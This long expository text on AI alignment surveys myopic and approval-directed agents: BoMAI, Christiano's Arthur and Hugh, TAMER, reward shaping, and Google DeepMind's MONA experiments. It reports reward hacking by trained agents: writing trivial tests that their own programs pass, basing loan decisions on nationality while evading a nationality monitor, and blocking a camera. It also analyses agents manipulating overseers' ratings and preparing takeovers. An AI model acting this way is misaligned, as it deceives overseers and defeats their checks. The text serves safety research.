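Unlike Hutter's self-optimising agent, BoMAI has a fixed horizon and is guaranteed only to match a mentor. If ordinary work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, BoMAI starts a setup only if it takes less than half an episode. A designer could lengthen the episodes, but the operator has to stay in the room until each one ends. With one-minute steps and an eight-hour episode, the longest acceptable setup is just under four hours.

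BoMAI's guarantee is weaker than Hutter's, but it applies in environments with traps, where Hutter's doesn't. In the up-or-down environment, BoMAI may never find the hidden reward if its mentor never plays down for long enough. Unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, though, it doesn't have to enter every possible trap to check for hidden rewards. BoMAI can still fall into a trap through the mentor's mistakes, or through its own while its model is inaccurate, and the guarantee is then relative to a mentor in the same trap.

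Judged by whether the designer's task gets done, BoMAI can outperform AIXI. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it would eventually seize control of its reward. If the safety theorem's assumption holds, BoMAI eventually has to earn its reward from the person in the room, so it keeps working on tasks that person can judge before the door opens.

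## Paying the agent a human estimate of long-run value at each step

BoMAI's operator could reward a drug proposal according to its estimated chance of success, years before any trial ended. At every step of any task, a human can likewise estimate how much future good the agent's action will lead to and immediately give the agent that estimate as its whole reward for the step. An agent that optimises only its current reward may then start a long project, because the first step already brings a high reward. The capability this recovers depends on how accurate the estimates are, and its safety depends on keeping the agent's horizon at a single step.

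### Approval and credit assignment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea in 2014 under the name "approval-directed agents". In his proposal, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects better consequences from it, so his ratings are long-run value estimates. Christiano expected such an agent to fail less severely than one with a goal of its own, because careless ratings would make Arthur's work mediocre but wouldn't lead it to pursue a mistaken goal with all its ability.

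The ratings have to reflect the size of the stakes, because Arthur is often unsure how Hugh will rate an action. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead counts 1 for the time saved and −1,000 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of about −9 and Arthur takes the detour.

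*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone) describes an earlier method for training real systems, called TAMER. A human trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted signal, ignoring the action's effect on later states. Its discount factor is therefore 0, and the trainer's signals have to account for long-term effects. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) reported that algorithms seeking long-term reward demanded less of the trainer when they worked, but were harder to design. At the time, TAMER still outperformed the best of them on many complex tasks.

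Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, discuss TAMER as a form of myopic reinforcement learning. They suggest that myopic agents may be less prone to some harmful incentives, since schemes such as escaping containment can take several steps to earn reward. The main drawback they see is that the user has to solve the credit assignment problem, working out which actions lead to an outcome. If an ordinary agent sends an email, the user can wait for the reply and reward that, and the learning algorithm passes credit back to the email. With a myopic agent, the user has to judge the email when the agent sends it. They think this limits the agent's ingenuity and leaves the user responsible for avoiding long-term harm, though myopic learning may be good enough for tasks where people find credit assignment reasonably easy.

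### What errors in the estimates cost

Ideally, the human would reward each action with its optimal action value, Q*(s, a). This is the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. The best long-run action is by definition the one with the highest Q*, so a one-step agent rewarded with Q* always takes it. The agent has a discount factor of 0, but it behaves like an agent that plans with the discount factor γ used in Q*.

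Real estimates contain errors. Suppose the estimate Q̂ is never more than e away from Q*. If the agent picks action a when the best action is a*, then Q̂(s, a) is at least as high as Q̂(s, a*), and so

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q̂(s, a) − e ≥ Q̂(s, a*) − e ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2e.

Each choice therefore costs at most 2e, compared with choosing the best action and continuing optimally. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted costs add up to at most

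2e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2e / (1 − γ).

Q* is a total of discounted rewards, without the division by Γₜ that kept earlier values between 0 and 1. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, Q* can reach 100, and an error of 0.1 in the human's estimate can reduce the agent's total discounted reward by 20.

The setup task comes close to this worst case. Suppose routine work earns 0.5 per step and a setup takes 36 steps, after which the agent earns 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, starting now is worth 69.64, and doing one more step of routine work before starting is worth 69.44. If the human underrates starting by 0.1 and overrates waiting by 0.1, waiting gets the slightly higher estimate, so the agent waits. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the agent never starts the setup. Doing routine work forever is worth 50, so the agent loses 19.64.

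The total grows with γ, so the human's estimates have to become more precise relative to the total.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Error that can cost a fifth of it | That error as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

An error of 0.5, half the maximum reward for a single step, makes the bound as large as the total and therefore useless.

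Often the loss is much smaller. An error that affects every action in a situation equally doesn't change their ranking, so it causes no loss. The agent also loses nothing if the best action always beats the second best by more than 2e. In the setup task, the gap between the best two actions is 0.2 at the start. It grows to about 7.6 once the agent has completed ten steps that it would lose by stopping, so the human's judgement matters most when the agent decides whether to start.

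### Evaluating an action and thinking of it

Christiano pointed out that the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the human, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, the agent plays the moves that the human thinks are good. Leike and colleagues recall a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A one-step agent that received a human's rating of each move wouldn't have played it.

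Still, a person can judge many things they couldn't do or think of. Leike and colleagues note that a user could teach a TAMER agent to do a backflip without being able to do one. But elsewhere they class value estimates, like demonstrations, as feedback that requires the user to know roughly how to do the task best. The two remarks are compatible. Someone who could rate every action accurately could in principle plan just as well by picking the action with the highest rating, but in practice there are too many actions to go through. The agent can learn to predict the ratings and search far more options than the human could.

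Searching more plans can make up for errors in the human's ratings. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a normal distribution, and a human planner thinks of ten plans and correctly picks the best. On average, that plan is 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. An agent that searches a million plans for the one the human would rate highest finds a plan whose rating is about 4.9 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between ratings and true value is 0.5, the agent's plan has a true value about 2.4 standard deviations above average, so it is better than the human's. If the correlation is below about 0.32, the human's plan is better on average.

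This assumes the errors in the ratings are also normally distributed. If one plan in a million contains an argument that makes the human wildly overrate it, a search over a million plans will probably find such a plan. BoMAI had the same problem with its neatly explained but worse drug.

A designer can raise the cap by helping the human evaluate. Leike and colleagues propose training each agent to help the user evaluate the next one. One reason they give for needing this help is that some effects are delayed, such as those of a new gene in an ecosystem. They leave open whether each assistant's errors would lead to larger errors in the agent it helps train. Under the bound above, even small persistent errors can cause large losses.

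### Means that pay like ends

Rewarding an agent with estimates of long-run value is safe only if the agent doesn't add them up across steps. Suppose an agent has money that is worth 10 when spent. With γ = 0.99, spending it now is worth 10 and waiting one step is worth 9.9, so a one-step agent that receives these estimates spends the money.

A two-step agent that receives the same estimates and adds them up gets 9.9 for holding the money and then 10 for spending it, a total of 19.9. Spending immediately gives it only 10, so it holds. The 9.9 was the human's estimate of what the money would later buy, so the total counts the purchase twice. If the agent replans at every step with a two-step window, it makes the same comparison each time and never spends the money. The same happens with any geometric discount factor above 0.01.

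So even a slightly longer horizon creates a long-horizon incentive that the human never had. The human wants money for what it can buy, but the agent wants to have it for as long as possible and has a reason to stop anyone from taking it away. The same would apply to anything the human rates highly because it is useful later, such as access to a computer or the cooperation of a colleague.

TAMER's designers found a similar problem in tests with human trainers, who tend to give more positive reward than negative. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards a goal and −1 for each step away from it. If the agent can walk a loop with three approved steps and one disapproved step, walking it forever is worth about 51 at a discount factor of 0.99. Ten approved steps that reach the goal and end the task are worth 9.6. An agent that maximizes only the next reward goes to the goal. The designers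 therefore recommended myopic learning for such tasks, but they later made longer horizons work by letting the tasks continue after the goal.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how severe the problem can be. In their example, an agent moves among a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward. It can reach the terminal goal only through the instrumental goal, and then returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time before leaving.

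Suppose each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time and the terminal goal gives a reward of 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly sets the reward for the instrumental goal to 5 instead of −1. An agent that maximises average reward stays at the instrumental goal, because staying earns 5 per step and a full round earns only about 1.03 per step. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

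Much smaller mistakes have the same effect. The instrumental goal is worth about 97 more in future reward than the common state, and the terminal goal about 99 more. If the agent's reward mixes the true reward with these values, the agent gets stuck once the values make up a little over 2% of the mixture. A one-step agent that receives only these values does as well as possible, since at the instrumental goal it chooses 99 over 97 and moves on.

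Marklund and colleagues also show that designers can make this mistake unintentionally. Designers often learn a reward function by fitting it to people's choices between short sequences of behaviour. If people compare single steps by what they expect to follow, the fitted function equals the long-run value plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove their main theorem only for the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of the mistake to be too strict for real settings. But they say the problem is likely when the agent can't return often to the most rewarding states and can stay in states that are useful but unrewarding.

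### Paying the change in estimated value

There is a standard way to give an agent hints without this side effect. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add a certain kind of payment to any reward function without changing which policies are optimal over an unlimited future. Let Φ(s) be the estimated value of being in situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer pays the true reward r plus the change in estimated value,

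r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the money example, Φ is 10 while the agent has the money and 0 after spending it. The reward is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 for spending and 0 + 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 for holding. These are the old estimates of 10 and 9.9 minus the 10 that the money was already worth. A two-step agent now gets 0 for spending immediately and −0.1 for holding first, so it spends.

Over several steps, most of the added payments cancel. The agent receives γΦ(s′) when it enters a situation and gives up Φ(s′) when it leaves, and the discount on the later step makes the two amounts equal. After n steps, the discounted total is

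r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't change Φ(s₀), the human's rating of its starting situation, but it can change Φ(sₙ), the rating of where it ends up. For an agent with an unlimited future, the weight γⁿ on Φ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. An agent with a window of n steps still has a reason to make that last rating as high as possible. With γ = 0.99 and a 20-step window, the weight is 0.82, so if the agent could use those 20 steps to make the human overrate its final situation by 10, it would give up as much as 8.2 in true reward to do so.

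### Horizons between one step and an unlimited future

If the human's estimates are poor, a designer may want the agent to look further ahead itself. Ching-An Cheng and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021, called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, with the aim of speeding up learning. The designer picks a number λ between 0 and 1, gives the agent a discount factor of λγ instead of γ, and pays it

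r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s′).

With λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies entirely on the estimates. With λ = 1, it ignores them and plans with the full factor γ. As λ rises, the agent's horizon grows and the weight on the estimate falls, so no future reward counts twice. In the money example with λ = 0.5, the agent receives 4.95 for holding the money for one step and values spending the 10 at the next step at another 4.95. The total of 9.9 is less than 10, so it spends the money now.

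If Φ is never off by more than e, an argument like the one for the first bound shows that the agent loses at most 2(1 − λ)γe / ((1 − λγ)(1 − γ)). The table uses γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1.

| λ | Steps holding 90% of the agent's discount weight | Largest loss from errors in the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19.8 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.99 | 115 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 209 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 230 | 0 |

A moderately longer horizon therefore does little to offset errors in the estimates, at least in the worst case. A 20-step horizon reduces the largest loss by less than a tenth, but is long enough for many of the schemes the short horizon was meant to prevent. To halve the loss, the agent needs a horizon about half as long as that of an agent without estimates.

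The table assumes that the agent predicts the consequences of its actions correctly. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that when an agent has learned its model from limited data, planning with a lower discount factor can give better results, even when those results are judged by the higher one. The more policies an agent compares, the more likely a bad one is to look best because of errors in the model. With a shorter horizon, fewer policies can rank first.

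For example, suppose each step of a 50-step project succeeds with probability 0.97, but the agent assumes success is certain because it has seen ten successes in ten attempts. If a step fails, the agent permanently returns to routine work, which pays 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent estimates that the project is worth 0.605. The project actually succeeds only 22% of the time and is worth 0.457, less than the 0.5 from routine work. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.98 estimates the project at 0.364 and turns it down, which is the right decision even for someone whose own discount factor is 0.99.

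This advantage shrinks as the model improves, so the best planning horizon grows with the amount of data, in line with Hutter's convergence results for AIXI. The same effect helps explain why a human's estimates can be useful early on. The human may know about the 0.97 from experience the agent lacks.

### Which incentives remain

An agent that receives value estimates can have three incentives: to do what the human thinks will turn out well later, to influence the human's estimate of the current action, and to influence the human's later estimates. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) gives a test for telling which of these an agent has, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to influence something if it lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to a quantity the agent is maximising. If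 every such path also runs through a later action of the agent, the incentive is only to get better information. Otherwise the incentive is to control the thing, which the paper calls a tampering incentive.

The first incentive is the purpose of the method. It also separates the 50-step takeover from the equally long legitimate project, which a short horizon alone can't do. The human rates the first step of the project at 60.5, compared with 60.4 for doing routine work first, and gives the first step of the takeover a low rating, so the one-step agent starts the project and not the takeover. This works only if the human recognises the takeover. If the human mistakenly thinks that collecting passwords is a useful step, the agent collects passwords.

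The second incentive also remains at a horizon of one step. The current reward depends on the human's opinion of the action, so the agent gains by choosing actions that look better than they are. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe a related problem for an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. A high reward may mean that the world is in a good state, or the goal may be the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can rule out the second possibility. The agent therefore has an incentive to intervene in how it gets its reward. They discuss myopia as one of five approaches to avoiding this, and have concerns about all of them.

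Christiano's version weakens the second incentive by comparing all actions from the same point of view. Suppose Hugh would rate action Y at 0.6 and action X at 0.5, but doing X would make him rate everything 0.2 higher. An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives does X, because X gets 0.7 and Y gets 0.6. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same state of mind, so Y is 0.1 ahead whether or not Hugh's ratings are inflated.

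This protection fails if manipulating Hugh changes his ranking. Suppose Hugh normally rates leaving him alone at 0.8 and manipulating him at 0.1, but would rate them at 0.1 and 1 after being manipulated. Arthur doesn't know in advance whether Hugh will have been manipulated when he gives the ratings, since that depends on what Arthur does. If Arthur thinks the chance that it will manipulate Hugh is above about 44%, manipulation has the higher expected rating, so Arthur manipulates him and its prediction comes true. An agent that maximises the reward it receives manipulates Hugh whatever it predicts about its own behaviour, because 1 is more than 0.8.

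The third incentive disappears at a horizon of one step, because later ratings aren't part of what the agent maximises. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that tries to imitate humans. A myopic imitator would never give a person a simple plan just to make their behaviour easier to imitate later.

A one-step agent has no reason to stop people from changing the ratings it will receive in future. Everitt and Hutter call this weak corrigibility. Strong corrigibility would also require the agent to keep people able to correct it, for example by repairing a broken communication channel. A one-step agent does this only if the human gives the repair a high rating.

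| Incentive | One step | Several steps, adding up the estimates | Several steps, paying the change in estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do what the human thinks pays off later | Yes | Distorted, because means pay like ends | Yes |
| To influence the current estimate | Yes | Yes | Only if the effect lasts to the end of the window |
| To influence later estimates | No | Yes | Only the last one |

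The first column holds only if the human makes the estimate before the action's later effects arrive. Suppose the user waits twenty steps to see how an email turned out before rating the decision to send it. The rating is more accurate, but the agent now gains from an email that starts a twenty-step effort to mislead the user, because the effort can succeed before the rating is made, even though the reward is still for a single step. A large enough action can cause the same problem on its own, such as launching a program that takes control of the rating system before the rating arrives. The designer therefore has to keep actions small and rate them quickly, which makes credit assignment harder.

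To do well under this scheme, an agent must predict Q*, which usually means reasoning about consequences far in the future. An agent that learns to do this in training may also come to care about those consequences. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that gradient descent might produce agents that behave well in training while pursuing other goals. A truly myopic agent would have no reason to deceive in this way, because the deception gives up reward now for reward later, but rewarding a network one step at a time doesn't guarantee that it becomes myopic. This problem doesn't arise for a universal agent, because its horizon is part of its definition.

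## Experiments with myopic optimisation and non-myopic approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained agents on one-step rewards that include a forecast of long-run value, a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They tested it on language models and on a small planner in a gridworld, not on universal agents, so the results can't confirm or refute any theorem about AIXI. The experiments show whether an agent stops preparing a scheme when training no longer passes later rewards back to earlier actions, and which kinds of approval bring the scheme back.

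MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want, and the hack is multi-step when it needs at least two steps. The slow takeover from the first section is an example. MONA does not address single-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear.

### The objective and the incentive theorem

At each step, in situation s, a MONA agent takes the action a that maximises

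rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment, and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If that estimate were perfect, the agent would act optimally over the whole task, like the one-step agent that received Q* in the previous section.

Approval from an imperfect overseer can also help. Suppose the overseer rates each action by the reward they would expect if they took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then does at least as well as the overseer from every state. For example, an overseer who never starts the 36-step setup from the previous section, but would finish one already under way, values routine work at 50 and starting the setup at 69.6 (with γ = 0.99), so the agent starts it at once. If the overseer would instead abandon the setup at the next step, starting it is worth only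 49.5 to them, and the agent stays with routine work. The agent therefore takes on only the long projects that its overseer would finish.

The incentive theorem applies the previous section's test, which traces paths from an action to what the agent maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step i affects every later state and reward, and the agent maximises the sum of those rewards, so it has a control incentive over all those states and rewards. A MONA agent maximises only the reward and approval at step i, so it has a control incentive over the state, reward and approval at that step but not at later steps.

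The theorem assumes a diagram with no arrow from later states to the current approval, so it applies only when the overseer rates the action without seeing what follows.

### Tests written by the agent they grade

In the code task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes ten tests for a programming problem, each pairing an input with the correct output. A fixed language model rates the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but is not told to check how much of the problem they cover. Gemini then writes a program. Its reward for the program is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Because the model could already solve such problems, they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

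Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, and differed only in that ordinary training also reinforced the choice of tests with the reward for the program. Suppose an honest program would pass seven of ten thorough tests, and any program would pass ten trivial ones. Trivial tests would then raise the program's reward by 0.3. The test-writing reward has a weight of only 0.1, so even if the rater gave trivial tests 0 instead of 1, the ordinary agent would still gain 0.2 overall. MONA reinforces the choice of tests with only the test-writing reward, so the agent gains nothing from the program's reward by making them easy.

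Over ten random seeds per method, the ordinary agent earned more training reward, but the MONA agent's programs did better on thorough held-out tests. Both agents improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps, though the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. By about step 500, it was often writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent switched to programs that returned a constant.

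Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why the model trained with MONA didn't write trivial tests too. Trivial tests can be correct, and if the rater checked only correctness, they would get the same reward as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the model doesn't tend to write such tests at the start, and MONA doesn't push it towards them. He added that the rater probably favours more comprehensive tests, although it isn't instructed to. The team had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. The comparison therefore shows that passing the later reward back caused the hack, but the good tests under MONA may be due in large part to the rater and the model's existing habits.

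In the same task, MONA did not prevent a one-step hack in which the program lists the expected answer to each test. The penalty for long code discouraged this hack.

### A loan task with a monitor

In a second language-model task, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. By design, nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

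Across five seeds, ordinary training produced agents that scored above the best score possible without using nationality, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced these agents' performance, which showed that their decisions depended on it. MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the same change made no difference to its performance.

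The approval never rewarded the agent for including useful facts in the summary, yet the agent's decisions were good. Lindner suggested that this was because the applications were short and the agent could repeat nearly everything relevant. He expected performance to drop if the applications were long and the summary's length was limited.

### A camera that the agent can block

The gridworld allows longer plans. It has four by four squares, a hole in one corner, two boxes, and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box in the hole. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can push in both. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5, which is less than the reward for the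 second box. An agent that plans over the whole episode therefore gains by blocking the camera whenever it has time to push in both boxes.

In the main version, the agent calculates its policy exactly from the rules, as AIμ does, so if it leaves the camera alone, the reason is its objective and not a failure to discover the trick. The approval is the future reward expected from each situation under a policy that pushes in exactly one box, and it is added to the environment's reward.

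With exact approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. Without approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task. The approval therefore restored an ability that the short horizon had removed, but the approval came from a policy that could already do the task perfectly. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more and more starting positions, until it always did so. The change came when the horizon was long enough to include both blocking the camera and collecting the extra reward.

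To imitate a less reliable overseer, the researchers added random noise to the approval. An agent with a very short horizon then often failed the task. A somewhat longer horizon let it correct the errors by its own planning, and a much longer one led it back to the camera hack. Lindner put the usable range at roughly 5 to 15 steps. More noise raises the lower end of this range, because the agent has to plan further ahead to make up for bad approval, but hardly changes the upper end. With very heavy noise, the agent was worse at avoiding the hack than with no approval.

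Random noise is a mild test compared with the worst-case errors in the previous section. Filan pointed out that human mistakes tend to follow a pattern, and Lindner agreed that systematic bias could be more of a problem. He expected that people would rarely reward the preparations for a hack by accident, but called the question open.

In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started hacking. Designers could use this to choose a horizon if they knew how many steps the shortest hack takes, but they usually don't.

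For horizons between one step and the whole episode, Farquhar and colleagues propose M-step myopia. The agent maximises the sum of the environment's rewards over the next M steps and a single approval term at the end of that window. The cutoff is hard, and counting approval once avoids the double counting described in the previous section.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets a total of −91. For the same reason, a short horizon can't guarantee safety, since the first move of a long reward hack may look good within it.

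In a repeat of the comparison using a neural network that learned by trial and error, the network learned to block the camera under ordinary training and to push in one box under MONA. MONA also corrected a network that had started out always blocking the camera, so it does more than steer the agent away from discovering the hack. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released data from such runs and found hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0.0% for MONA, with intended behaviour in 7.7% and 99.9% of cases respectively. This confirms the published figures but does not fully repeat the training.

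### Approval from a copy that finishes the task

In the main loan experiment, the approval for a summary came from a monitor that read only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues then tried a source of approval that looks better informed. After each summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised one step at a time, and it couldn't coordinate with its later self because the frozen copy never changed.

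Multi-step reward hacking reappeared. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to base its decisions on nationality, and changing the nationality in an application again changed the decision.

The rewards explain why. A decision based on cash flow earns 0.4 on average, while one based on nationality earns 1. The monitor's rating doesn't depend on the decision, so a summary that reveals the nationality without triggering the monitor earns nothing extra. When the approval is the frozen copy's reward, the same summary can earn up to 0.6 more at the first step. In the diagram, the approval now depends on a later state, which adds a path that the incentive theorem requires to be absent.

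The long-horizon incentive therefore returned, although the agent's horizon was still one step. The frozen copy predicts the final reward much better than the monitor does, but that reward is flawed because it is higher when the agent uses nationality. Accurate estimates of it give even a one-step agent a reason to exploit the flaw.

This is one experiment in a two-step task. In the gridworld, the approval was also the reward that another policy would collect by finishing the task, but the agent didn't hack. The two results are compatible because the policies that finished the task behaved differently. The gridworld policy would never push in a second box, so a blocked camera was no use to it, whereas the frozen copy could complete the loan hack without planning to.

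Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. That is stricter than the two results require, since approval based on outcomes is safe if whoever finishes the task would never complete the hack. But a designer who doesn't know what the hack is can't check that condition.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six sources of approval, which the table lists in roughly decreasing order of safety.

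| Source of the approval | How a multi-step hack could earn it |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The hack would have to fit the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer would have to see the preparation as useful |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor foresees a high reward, and the overseer doesn't learn why |
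| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent nudges the overseer into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer passes back the rewards | Every hack earns approval, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

An overseer who predicts how they would finish the task themselves is among the safest sources of approval, but can approve only plans they could complete. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers should often predict instead how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. This allows more plans, and the main language-model experiments used this kind of approval. Nobody has yet tested the full range of approval sources in a realistic setting, so their safety ranking rests mostly on argument, supported by the frozen-copy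 experiment.

According to Filan, a careful forecast does harm when the overseer foresees a high reward but not the bad way the agent will get it. If the overseer doesn't foresee the reward, the action earns no approval for it, and if they foresee both the reward and the bad method, they disapprove. For example, an agent might set up a company or write a program to pursue a target, and the overseer can predict that the target will be met without being able to predict the methods.

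Lindner thought this combination unlikely when a person imagines what will happen, but accepted that a prediction market could produce it, because some traders might work out how the hack leads to reward and bid up the forecast. He said the team had no general solution to outcomes leaking into approval.

An overseer may also need to see some of the results of the agent's actions. In the discussion of a blog post about *MONA* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah), a reader worried that an agent using a computer would learn actions that impress its judges but don't work. Shah replied that he would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opened, though still not how the task turned out. He considered this safe and expected it to prevent many simple mistakes.

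### Approval learned from examples

A practical system would probably learn to predict approval, as TAMER did. Heath tried this in the camera gridworld. He trained one model to predict the probability that a move would lead to the intended result and another to predict the probability of a hack, and used the difference between the two probabilities as the agent's reward. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval.

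Heath warned that the low hacking rate may mean little, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were tried with only one random seed. More training might produce a capable agent or bring the hacking back. Heath's method also needs examples of hacks to learn from, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise them.

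### What the method costs

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training, since it doesn't maximise the total. They also say that Move 37, the AlphaGo move from the previous section that top players at first took for a blunder, would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that the example was that clear. Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, thought about the move for a long time and didn't dismiss it, and commentators seemed to understand it once it was played. Some opening moves that programs have discovered are harder for people to appreciate, but looking about ten moves ahead is often enough. Filan proposed training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of each position, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected that a program with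 good approval could become significantly superhuman, because judging moves is easier than inventing them, though it would miss some exceptional ones. That experiment would test how capable the method can make an agent much better than the published tasks do. In those tasks the ordinary agent got its extra reward by hacking, so none of them contains a good long-range strategy that the overseer fails to foresee.

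The researchers also chose tasks in which ordinary training would lead to reward hacking. They built another task in which two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at low prices. The models sometimes explored such deals but settled on competitive bidding under both methods, so the comparison was inconclusive. Lindner said the team had started with more realistic tasks, but multi-step reinforcement learning was hard to get working on language models at the time.

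In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised that current systems probably didn't need MONA, and that developers should first improve their monitoring. Shah explained that there was little serious reward hacking yet. The paper makes an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach the agent to evade it, as in the loan task.

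A developer who uses MONA has to decide how much the agent may do in one step. Lindner suggested choosing the longest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. That step may be short for a very capable agent.

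## Long projects carried out by many short-horizon systems

An overseer who rewards a system for long-run value has to forecast that value at every step. People can avoid most of this forecasting if they keep the long plan themselves, divide it into pieces that each produce something they can check, and give each piece to a system that optimizes only the reward for that piece. BoMAI's operators would do this when they carried trial results into a new episode. How much capability this recovers depends on how much valuable work can be divided this way and on whether people can keep judging each piece early.

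### Work that stands on its own merits

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022) that most valuable work divides this way. Software, a bridge design and a scientific paper are short-term products in their sense, because people can evaluate them once they are finished. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design for stability before it is built. A company's strategy is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

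Barak and Edelman argued against the prediction that AI systems with long-term goals will take control from people. They said this could happen only if, in several key domains, systems with long-term goals were the only powerful ones. Otherwise those systems would face people equipped with short-term ones. Barak and Edelman imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and doubted that the second would have much of an advantage.

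Barak and Edelman's main reason is that extra skill helps less as the horizon grows. If the errors in a forecast double every day, a forecaster whose starting measurements are a thousand times more accurate gains only ten days. Beyond some point, a rule of thumb does as well as the best model. They also cited Swedish army entrance tests, in which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much.

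Paul Christiano, who had proposed approval-directed agents, replied in the online discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay. He thought the test scores showed almost nothing, since executives also rely on experience and on abilities the test doesn't measure. If anything, he thought, their high pay suggests that ability matters. But he agreed that AI systems would probably have their comparative advantage in short, well-defined decisions.

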